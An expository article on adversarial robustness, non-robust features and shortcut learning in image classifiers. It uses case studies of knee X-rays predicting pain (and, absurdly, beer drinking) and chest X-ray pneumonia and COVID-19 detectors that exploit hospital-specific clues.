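- A useful feature is *robust* if the correlation survives an attacker who makes the worst permitted change δ to every image. The average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) must be at least some γ above 0.
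- A *non-robust feature* is useful, but the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Faint patterns are easier for an attacker to exploit than bold ones. Suppose f measures how strongly a pattern appears in an image, as a weighted sum of pixel values divided by that sum's standard deviation σ. An attacker who may move an image by a total distance ε can lower y·f(x) by ε/σ, which reduces the correlation from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. If ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, a bold pattern with σ = 5 keeps a correlation of 0.2, while a faint one with σ = 0.5 drops to −0.7 and now indicates the wrong class. The two patterns are equally useful on unaltered images, so ordinary training does not favor the bold one.

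### A training set without the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and trucks. They could not delete the non-robust features from a photograph directly, so they used a network to filter them out.

The researchers first trained a robust network, meaning one that withstands small perturbations to an image. Just before its output, this network turns each image into a list of numbers, the features it uses to choose a class. For each training photograph, say of a dog, the researchers picked another photograph at random and altered it over 1,000 steps until its list of numbers nearly matched the dog's. They labelled the result "dog". The features that the robust network uses now fit the label, and anything else left in the picture comes from a random photograph with no systematic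 link to dogs. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they built a second set of pictures the same way, but used an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.5) | Price in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 0.0% | |
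| Perturbation-resistant, original photographs | 90.83% | 70.90% | 4.42 |
| Ordinary, set filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 21.85% | 9.85 |
| Ordinary, set filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.0% | 7.57 |

Accuracy fell by 9.85 points when the invisible patterns were filtered out, but the control suggests that much of this loss has another cause. The control's filter would not be expected to remove non-robust features, yet accuracy still fell by 7.57 points, probably because the altered pictures are imperfect copies of what the filter detects. Accuracy on the two filtered sets differed by only 2.28 points. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the difference reversed. The robustly filtered set gave 84.5% accuracy and the control 81.5%, compared with 94.1% for the original photographs.

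Crawford and colleagues also found that the filtering is incomplete. Under a stronger attack, a network trained on the robustly filtered pictures was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist perturbations. Most of the successful attacks on the first network worked by changing non-robust features. Their explanation is that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, and ordinary training can pick these up again. The perturbation-resistant network in the table therefore gives a cleaner estimate of the loss in accuracy, 4.42 points.

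### Pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues built the other training set to test whether the invisible patterns are enough on their own. They trained an ordinary classifier and chose a wrong class for each training photograph. They altered each photograph, within a total distance of 0.5, so that the classifier would assign it to that class, and then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new set contains, for example, clear pictures of dogs labelled "frog". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

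When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Visible features may account for a small part of this accuracy, because the perturbation can shift them slightly too. To control for this, they made a second version in which the wrong class followed a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled a frog and every frog a horse. A network that learned from visible features would then call real dogs frogs and do worse than guessing. The network trained on this version was still right 43.7% of the time. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% in their replication of the two experiments.

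These results are hard to explain unless the perturbations carry information about the classes they imitate. They show that the patterns are more than noise memorized from one training set. But the test and training photographs come from the same collection, so the patterns could still be shortcuts.

Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that while a model relies on such patterns, an explanation of its decisions can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only the ears and the tail, for example, omits part of what determined the answer.

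### Adversarial training and its current cost

The usual way to make a network resist perturbations is *adversarial training*. Each training step searches for the permitted change to each image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly. Relying on features that these changes can reverse now increases the error, so the model learns to depend on features that survive them.

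The features that survive adversarial training tend to be ones that people can see. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) mapped which pixels most affected two classifiers' decisions on a CT scan of a kidney. The adversarially trained model's map concentrated on relevant anatomy, while the ordinary model's looked almost like random noise. Adversarial training therefore favours visible evidence, but it is only a loose legibility constraint because nobody has to name that evidence. A person still has to work out what the model uses.

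*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, using 186 adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard. The fairest comparison covers the 90 models for which there is a published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. In the table, 8/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

| Images | Permitted change | Models | Average accuracy lost on unaltered images |
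|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 points |

Compared with the best ordinary models of any design, robust models lose an average of 7.7 to 29.5 points, but those figures also reflect differences between designs. Even the matched comparison is approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from papers and model collections without retraining the networks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The gap has been narrowing. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.56% accuracy on unaltered images in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024.

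The loss of accuracy also grows with the size of the changes that the model must withstand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared versions of one network on ImageNet. The ordinary version was 76.15% accurate. Accuracy fell to 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8% for versions that had to withstand changes up to a distance of 0.5, 1 and 3, respectively.

These figures are net losses. At a distance of 1, the ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.0% of the images, and the reverse was true for 4.3%, a net loss of 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine patterns misled the ordinary network on the smaller group. Removing fine detail from those images let it classify up to 31.8% of them correctly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had selected images that the network got wrong, so almost any alteration could only raise its accuracy. Cropping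 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but others replaced them and the group's size hardly changed. Chance may therefore partly determine which images are in the group.

### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

Giving up useful evidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the loss to adversarial training's use of large perturbations on images that the model classifies correctly but only by a narrow margin. These perturbations make the model learn a needlessly complicated boundary between classes. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, weaker perturbations for these images improved ordinary accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, so that part of the loss is avoidable.

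Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a more basic alternative. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The overlap normally causes little interference, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their effects on one target add up. To resist this, the network has to reduce the overlap, which leaves room for fewer features of any kind. Accuracy would then fall because the network has lost capacity, even if people recognize every feature it loses.

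Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial models that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They have only indirect evidence that adversarial training has the same effect in a full-sized image network, where they had no way to vary superposition directly. They also suggest that a new network can learn from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations carry overlapping traces of useful features.

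If either account is even partly right, only part of the 4 to 14 point losses in Bunzel's comparison comes from giving up patterns that people cannot see. A better training method or a larger network might remove the rest.

### Are the patterns valid evidence?

Mouton and colleagues tested this on five sets of small medical images, using both the original test images and versions with added noise, blur, compression or altered contrast. The ordinary model was more accurate on the original images in every set, but the adversarially trained model did better on the altered images in four of the five. The table shows two of the sets, scored by balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

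| Images | Test data | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model | Price in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Original | 88.55% | 76.08% | 12.47 |
| Tissue slides | Altered | 24.89% | 45.78% | −20.89 |
| Retinal scans | Original | 82.90% | 72.60% | 10.30 |
| Retinal scans | Altered | 27.72% | 60.90% | −33.18 |

This is a good reason to avoid depending on faint patterns where image quality varies, but it doesn't show that the patterns are accidental. Blur can erase a real sign of disease as easily as a meaningless texture. Enough blur would also hide a hairline fracture on an X-ray. Mouton and colleagues note that they tested only artificial changes, not images from independent sources, and that training on altered images might have narrowed the gap.

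Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, changed the learning method instead. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under many learning methods, not just one. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each in four ways. One method used labels. The other three used only images and trained the network to match two altered copies of a picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural photographs.

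The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, although the non-robust features had worked well in training with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only within the kind of learning that produced them.

That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. Training without labels should do little to amplify a faint pattern, even one that predicts the class well. A network trained to fill in hidden patches, for example, reduces its error most by getting the large shapes and colours right. The experiment shows that the patterns are a small part of what can be learned about an image. It does not test whether they would still predict the label in photographs from another source.

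### Buckner's third category

The philosophy paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) objects to treating signal and noise as the only options. Ilyas and colleagues give good evidence that the patterns are more than noise, but the patterns might still be *artifacts*, which arise from the way a device or a program processes its input. Lens flare, for example, reveals where a bright light is and how strong it is, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape, which comes partly from the lens. Photographers can use a flare as evidence because they know what causes it, while someone who took it for an object would make mistakes.

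The *Gibbs phenomenon* is a mathematical example. When a finite sum of smooth waves approximates a function with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot is therefore useful for locating the jump accurately but misleading for estimating the function's value near it.

Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Those contrasts may be essential to explaining a mating display. A neural network might likewise detect real patterns that people can't see, and Buckner speculates that successful predictions of protein folding depend on complex patterns of this kind.

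Buckner recommends telling the cases apart by finding out which design choices produce which features, and by checking whether a feature appears under very different learning methods. The later results of Li and colleagues count against the non-robust features on the second check, though they are only one piece of evidence. Another test is whether intervening on a feature changes the thing it predicts. Buckner used to get a visual migraine when cycling through a particular German forest in bright sun. The migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it would not have changed the trees. If scientists could use a pattern in a protein to control how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is more than an artifact.

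### Patterns entangled with visible features, and patterns that mean nothing

Some non-robust features may be small pieces of things that people recognize. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers as examples. They trained networks on pictures relabelled as in the second construction above, then tested them on pictures filtered to keep only robust features. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

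Accuracy on the robustly filtered CIFAR-10 pictures was 21% to 23% with randomly chosen wrong labels, against 10% for guessing. It was 11% to 14% with the fixed rule, which penalizes any use of visible features. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy with the fixed rule was 22% to 24%, against about 11% for guessing. These results suggest some entanglement, but the effect on CIFAR-10 is small. The test also assumes that the filter removed every non-robust feature, and later work by Crawford and colleagues casts doubt on that.

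At the other extreme, some adversarial examples seem to use no feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues call these *adversarial bugs*. To identify them, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation that fooled the original also affected the copies. If it hardly affected them, it had probably exploited a quirk of the original's weights. By their loosest criterion, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by 1/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255.

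Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer for about 86% of bugs, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label. Networks trained on relabelled bugs did about as well as guessing on real photographs, so bugs contain almost no evidence about the classes. A model can therefore become immune to them without giving up any useful feature, which means that part of the robustness from adversarial training should not reduce accuracy.

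### Why robustness is only a proxy for recognition

Experiments on robustness are an imperfect measure of how much accuracy a model loses when it is restricted to evidence people recognize, because people do not recognize every robust feature and some features they do recognize are not robust. For example, a person may recognize a small or faint feature, such as whiskers, that adversarial training can discourage the model from using. The resulting loss of accuracy would come from discarding evidence that people recognize.

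Many shortcuts are easy to see, such as the snow behind a husky or the sky behind a bird. An imperceptible change to the pixels cannot remove these backgrounds, so adversarial training gives a model no reason to ignore them. A test based on small perturbations would not flag them as irrelevant, because it checks only roughly whether people can see a feature.

The definition also doesn't measure visibility exactly, because it uses a mathematical distance between images that doesn't match human perception. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance, even though nobody notices the shift. Researchers also choose the permitted distance, and a feature that counts as robust at 0.5 may fail at 3. People are somewhat sensitive to what misleads the networks, too. Buckner cites one experiment in which altered images fooled people who had only a short time to look,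 and another in which people guessed better than chance which labels networks would give to images that look like nonsense.

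## Knee X-rays: one dataset, three different answers

Medical images allow a more direct comparison than robustness tests, because radiologists record scores for the features they recognize. Researchers can then compare a model limited to those scores with a network that can use the whole image. Three groups used the same collection of knee X-rays, and their results seem to disagree. One found that restricting a model to named features did not reduce accuracy. Another found that the radiologists' grade leaves out much of the information about pain in an X-ray. The third trained networks to predict from the X-rays whether people drank beer.

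### The X-rays, the grade and the pain score

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health that followed 4,796 people for ten years from 2004. Participants were 45 to 79 when they joined, and nearly all had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. They had regular X-rays and answered questions about each knee.

Radiologists gave each X-ray a Kellgren-Lawrence grade (KLG), a measure from 1957 that runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe disease). The grade reflects signs such as bone spurs, a narrowed gap between the bones, and sclerosis (hardened bone that looks whiter on an X-ray). Two readers graded each image, and a third helped settle the more serious disagreements.

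Patients reported their pain through the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS). Its pain scale runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain) and combines answers about activities such as fully straightening the knee. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that, for people of this age, only a change of 20 points or more reliably exceeds measurement error.

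The grade often doesn't match the pain score. Of the grade 0 X-rays that Hill and colleagues set aside for testing, 19.4% came from knees with enough pain to meet a standard threshold for significant symptoms (a KOOS of 86.1 or lower). Of the grade 4 X-rays, 26.9% came from knees with less pain than that. Doctors have often attributed this mismatch to causes outside the knee, such as stress or other illnesses. It could also mean that the grade leaves out something visible in the image.

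### Predicting the radiologists' grade

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on these X-rays as well as on birds. Their knee model predicted KLG using ten radiological features as its concepts: bone spurs and sclerosis at four places around the joint, and narrowing of the gap on its inner and outer sides. They left out eight rarer features, such as cysts, because there were too few examples to learn from and including them made the predicted grades less accurate. They also merged grades 0 and 1, so the outcome ran from 0 to 3.

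The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error.

| Model | RMSE | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | −0.006 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | −0.023 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | −0.023 |
| Unconstrained model | 0.441 | |
| Unconstrained, with features as a side task | 0.425 | |

Two of the bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the unconstrained model. Most of that advantage came from the extra labels in their training. The unconstrained network that learned the ten features as a side task came within 0.007 of those two bottlenecks, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

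There was little reason to expect the restriction to hurt performance here, because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. In the worked example from the first section, this means setting Var(U), the variance of the unnoticed signal, to zero. The net loss in performance is then −(1 − r)/2, which is never above zero. The bottleneck discards nothing the grade depends on and has less to learn from a limited sample. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential bottleneck performed about as well as the unconstrained model did with all of it.

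Koh and colleagues derive a similar advantage for a linear model. They compare the estimation error of an independent bottleneck with that of an unconstrained model. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input variables, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, and answers nine times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.109, so the bottleneck has about a ninth of the estimation error. The derivation assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, which rules out a lasting loss from the start.

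How the study collected its labels ties the features to the grade even more closely. Readers scored joint-space narrowing for everyone, but scored the other features only in people who had a KLG of at least 2 in one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues set the missing scores to zero, so a person's grades helped determine whether the other features could score above zero.

The same problem affects any study that uses human judgements as the correct answers, because a model can't get credit for detecting something that people missed. Suppose a faint texture in the bone revealed inflammation that radiologists overlook. A network that raised its predicted grade because of the texture would be scored as less accurate, since its grade would be further from theirs. Restricting a model to evidence that people recognize could still lower its score, though, because radiologists may also respond to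 cues they can't name.

### Predicting the patients' pain

In 2021, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues published a study that replaced the radiologists' judgement with the patients' own reports. Their data had 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 people. They trained and tuned a network on 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295, who accounted for 11,320 observations. Koh and colleagues took their data preparation procedure from a 2019 version of this work and had the same number of people in their test set, so the main difference between the two studies is what the models predicted.

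The network received an X-ray of both knees and predicted the KOOS pain score for one of them. As a side task, it learned to predict KLG and 18 other radiological features, which made it more likely to represent medically meaningful parts of the image. It could still use anything else in the X-ray. The final score averaged the predictions of five such networks and can be read as a measure of how painful a knee looks.

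On the test set, the algorithm's score explained 16% of the variation in pain (R² = 0.16), and KLG explained 10% (R² = 0.10). Pierson's team allowed each grade its own predicted pain level, so KLG did not lose accuracy by having to fit a straight line. The gain looks small in KOOS points. Pain scores had a standard deviation of 16.2, so the typical error was about 14.8 points for the algorithm and 15.4 for KLG.

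The algorithm made a larger difference to the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients. Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse. To see how much of this gap the X-rays could account for, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted pain from race and a measure of severity. The coefficient on race was the gap that remained after accounting for severity.

| Severity measure | Remaining racial gap | Share accounted for |
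|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| KLG | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Algorithm's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The score also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32% versus 16%) and education (30% versus 8%). A measure can explain little of the differences between individuals and still account for much of the difference between groups, because individual differences largely average out.

The racial makeup of the training data also mattered. When Pierson's team removed every Black patient from the training set, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as KLG did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as KLG.

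### Comparing the network with more than the grade

KLG is a weak stand-in for everything that radiologists recognize. It reduces an image to one of five levels and is meant to describe the severity of disease, not to predict pain. Radiologists can see differences between knees with the same grade, such as where the bone spurs are and which side of the joint has narrowed. The 0.06 difference in R² therefore combines the value of unrecognized features with the value of recognized ones that the grade leaves out.

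Pierson's team also compared the network with measures from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, which show soft tissue as well as bone. These scans were available for 22% of the observations. Radiologists had scored damage to the cartilage, bone marrow and meniscus (a pad of cartilage inside the knee), and the team reduced these scores to ten yes-or-no variables.

| Recognized evidence | Its R² for pain | Network's R² on the same data | Price in R² |
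|---|---|---|---|
| KLG | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Joint-space narrowing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| MRI findings | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MRI findings and X-ray features | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last row is the closest to a fair test, and there the loss from restricting a model to evidence people recognize is a third smaller than with KLG alone. The network used only an X-ray, while the restricted model also had information from an MRI, a more detailed scan. But that information was coded as ten yes-or-no variables, which can't represent everything a radiologist sees on the scan.

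Another comparison gives a similar figure. KLG and the 18 other X-ray features together explained 73% of the variation in the algorithm's score, leaving 27% unexplained. A one-point difference in the score went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain, or 0.95 points after controlling for the known features. The unexplained part of the score was therefore about as informative, point for point, as the whole score. Because it makes up 27% of the score's variance, it should add about 27% of the score's R² of 0.16, or 0.04, to the R² of the known features.

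Even 0.04 may overstate the contribution of features that nobody recognizes. Pierson's team set missing feature scores to zero, so a small bone spur in a person who never reached grade 2 could count as something the radiologists had missed. The network also saw both knees, which slightly improved its predictions, while KLG described only the knee in question. A doctor can also compare the two knees. A more direct test would train a bottleneck to predict pain from detailed scores for both knees, using the same training data as the unconstrained network.

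### Checks for clinics, race and image artifacts

Pierson's team tested several other explanations for the result. One was that the network's continuous score might have given it an advantage over the five-level KLG, so the team divided the score into five groups of the same sizes as the KLG groups. The R² fell only to 0.15, and the new levels matched KLG just 49% of the time, so the network was ranking knees differently from KLG.

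To check whether the network relied on clues specific to a clinic, the researchers trained it on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. The network had a higher R² than KLG at each new site. Its average R² was 0.13, compared with 0.10 for KLG and 0.14 for the original network, which was trained on all five sites. Using KLG instead of the network therefore lowered R² by about 0.03 at an unfamiliar site and 0.04 at a familiar one. At the new sites, the network's score accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for KLG.

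The network could also have estimated a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients. However, it predicted pain better than KLG did within every racial, income and education group examined. Controlling for race, income and education reduced the slope between the network's score and pain from 0.94 to 0.83. The score therefore does more than identify a patient's group, but the drop means that group membership could still contribute to its predictions.

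A broader check controlled for the recruitment site, the visit, age, sex, body mass index (BMI), previous knee injury or surgery, smoking, drinking and a few other variables. The slope fell to 0.77, and these variables explained 32% of the variation in the score. The score likely reflects BMI in part, because heavier people tend to have more knee pain and an X-ray probably reveals something about body weight. The network still outperformed KLG within each of four BMI ranges.

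The researchers also covered small regions of an X-ray one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the example they published, the most influential regions were in and around the joint. Among people with the same initial pain, a score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at a later visit.

Together, these checks are fairly strong evidence that the network did more than recognize clinics. They do not show what else it used, and Pierson's team said they could not identify the features. The team also called for validation in independent populations, since every site in the test belonged to the same study.

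### Predicting beer and refried beans

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling, researchers at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, gave networks the deliberately absurd task of using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers ruled out chance as the explanation but stressed that knees contain no hidden information about diet.

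Differences between clinics are a likely explanation. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that identified the clinic behind an X-ray from this dataset with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes varied considerably between clinics. If refried beans are more popular near one clinic, a network can use signs of that clinic's equipment in the X-ray to predict who eats them. Some of the signal might also come from the body, since beer drinking may vary with sex and age, and both can affect how a knee looks.

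Hill, Koback and Schilling tried to remove such clues, including differences between clinics and X-ray machine manufacturers. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* describes these attempts as only marginally successful, because the networks found other patterns. They could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Removing shortcuts one by one is therefore very hard, which supports the case for restricting a model to a list of approved features. A bottleneck limited to bone spurs, sclerosis and joint-space narrowing would have had little chance of detecting the clinic, provided its concept scores were free of leakage.

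The experiment also shows that the price of legibility can be misleading when researchers calculate it from ordinary held-out data. Suppose that recognized features of the knee don't help predict whether someone eats beans, so a model restricted to them has an AUC of 0.5. The price of legibility would then be 0.13, even though the unconstrained model had learned nothing useful about the knee. Taken alone, the 0.06 difference in R² for pain could be misleading in the same way.

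### How much of the pain result survives

The bean experiment shows that networks can find shortcuts in these X-rays, but not that the pain network relied on them. Hill, Koback and Schilling themselves write that their result "merely establishes potential". Pain, unlike bean eating, also has a plausible connection to the structure of the knee.

The test on new clinics is the best reason to think that the pain result is at least partly real. A network that had learned features specific to four clinics would gain little from them at a fifth, yet the pain network kept most of its advantage over KLG. The test is less informative about clues that all the clinics share. If several clinics, including the new one, used the same two types of machine and sent patients with worse pain to the same type, the network could still use machine type to predict pain. Controlling for other variables has a similar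 weakness, because it can remove only the influence of the variables included.

The saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image the network relied on, adds little reassurance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that the bean predictions also came with spurious saliency maps. A map centred on the joint shows where the network found its information but not what that information was, and an X-ray machine can leave its own texture on the joint as well as on the background.

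Some clues are hard to classify as either valid features or shortcuts. A network that predicts pain by estimating body weight from an X-ray may be accurate in any hospital. But if a surgeon reads its score as a measure of damage inside the joint, the patient could get the wrong treatment. Pierson's team simulated a rule that considered people for knee replacement if they had severe pain and severe disease. Replacing KLG with the algorithm's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The team called this analysis speculative because it did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether these patients would benefit.

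Restricting a model to the recorded features probably lost a small amount of real information about pain, less than the 0.06 difference from KLG suggests. The estimated difference was 0.04 against fuller sets of features and 0.03 against KLG at new sites. These two comparisons address different problems, and no single comparison addresses both.

### Other pain models and attempts to name the features

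A year before the bean experiment, Schilling's group published its own pain model using the same X-rays. Hill and colleagues trained it on 36,940 pairs of X-rays and pain scores and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. Its R² was 0.140, close to the result from Pierson's team. Hill and colleagues cropped each image to a 140-millimetre square around the joint, partly to keep out marks specific to each clinic. The signal is therefore unlikely to depend on labels or equipment near the edges of the image, though cropping does not change the texture of the joint.

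Hill and colleagues also emphasize that their model detected 56.0% of the painful knees that radiologists had given grade 0. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many painless grade-0 knees the model flagged, since flagging half of all knees at random would catch about half of the painful ones. At a similar pain threshold, across all grades, the model flagged 62% of the painful knees and 39% of the others. Like Pierson's team, the researchers did not know what in the image the model was using.

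Networks can also be trained for this task on ordinary clinical records from outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used X-rays of 17,157 patients at Emory University. Their four models predicted pain on a scale from 0 to 10 with an RMSE between 2.47 and 2.60. They don't report the error for KLG alone, so we can't tell how much accuracy would be lost by using only that grade. They also trained new models instead of testing the one from Pierson's team.

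In *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied 567 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative who had at least slight signs of the disease. Models using radiologists' X-ray scores reached an AUC of 0.680, models using their MRI scores reached 0.671, and models working directly from MRI images reached 0.690 to 0.698. Using the MRI scores instead of the images therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.02 to 0.03, but the researchers found no significant difference between the types of data.

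The researchers then trained a network on the MRI images, and a radiologist examined the regions it highlighted in 421 knees. The main finding was extra fluid or inflammation of the joint lining in 30.9% of the knees, cartilage loss in 30.6% and damage to the meniscus in 23.5%. Doctors already know all of these. However, the radiologist had selected knees in which the highlighted region focused on a single lesion, which leaves out the cases most likely to reveal a feature without a name.

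*Nomograms Based on X-Ray Radiomics for Predicting Pain Progression in Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) combines clinical information with texture measurements of the bone just beneath the cartilage to predict whether pain will get worse. Changes in this bone can lead nerves to grow into it, which is a biological reason to examine it. The location has a name and a possible link to pain, but the texture measurements may mean little to a radiologist.

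## Chest X-rays: hospital markers, hidden signals and masked images

Every check on the knee-pain network was done within one study. Chest X-rays allow harder tests because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them, and researchers can train a model in one health system and test it in another. These tests provide some of the strongest evidence that a model with access to the whole image will learn the wrong things. Few of them include a constrained model, so they provide less evidence about whether a constraint would help.

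### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the image

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new patients from these hospitals, but 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

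The higher figure is due in large part to the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the image, has an AUC of 0.861. At these rates, about 73% of the pairs that AUC compares combine a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. The rule ranks all of those pairs correctly, and it ties pairs from the same hospital, which count as half correct.

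When Zech and colleagues tested the network on one hospital at a time, so that identifying the hospital could not help it, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Both are below the 0.815 it scored in Indiana. The drop from 0.931 on the pooled data to 0.815 in Indiana therefore seems to reflect an inflated pooled score more than a loss of skill.

The team then tested whether differences between hospitals cause this problem. They built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

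| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed at the training hospitals and the worse it performed in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is imprecise, but the pattern is the same in both directions.

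A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 cells, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 cells, on average. The result for each cell also depends partly on the surrounding image, so the clues may be less widespread than this suggests. Similar clues probably let networks predict from knee X-rays whether patients drink beer.

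Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt this kind of detector. Its positive images came from scientific papers and websites, while nearly all its negative images came from NIH, so almost any difference between the two sources could help predict the diagnosis.

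DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from these sources and 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the detector lost about half its advantage over guessing. A second detector, trained on the Spanish images, fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first collection. This drop is more surprising because the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

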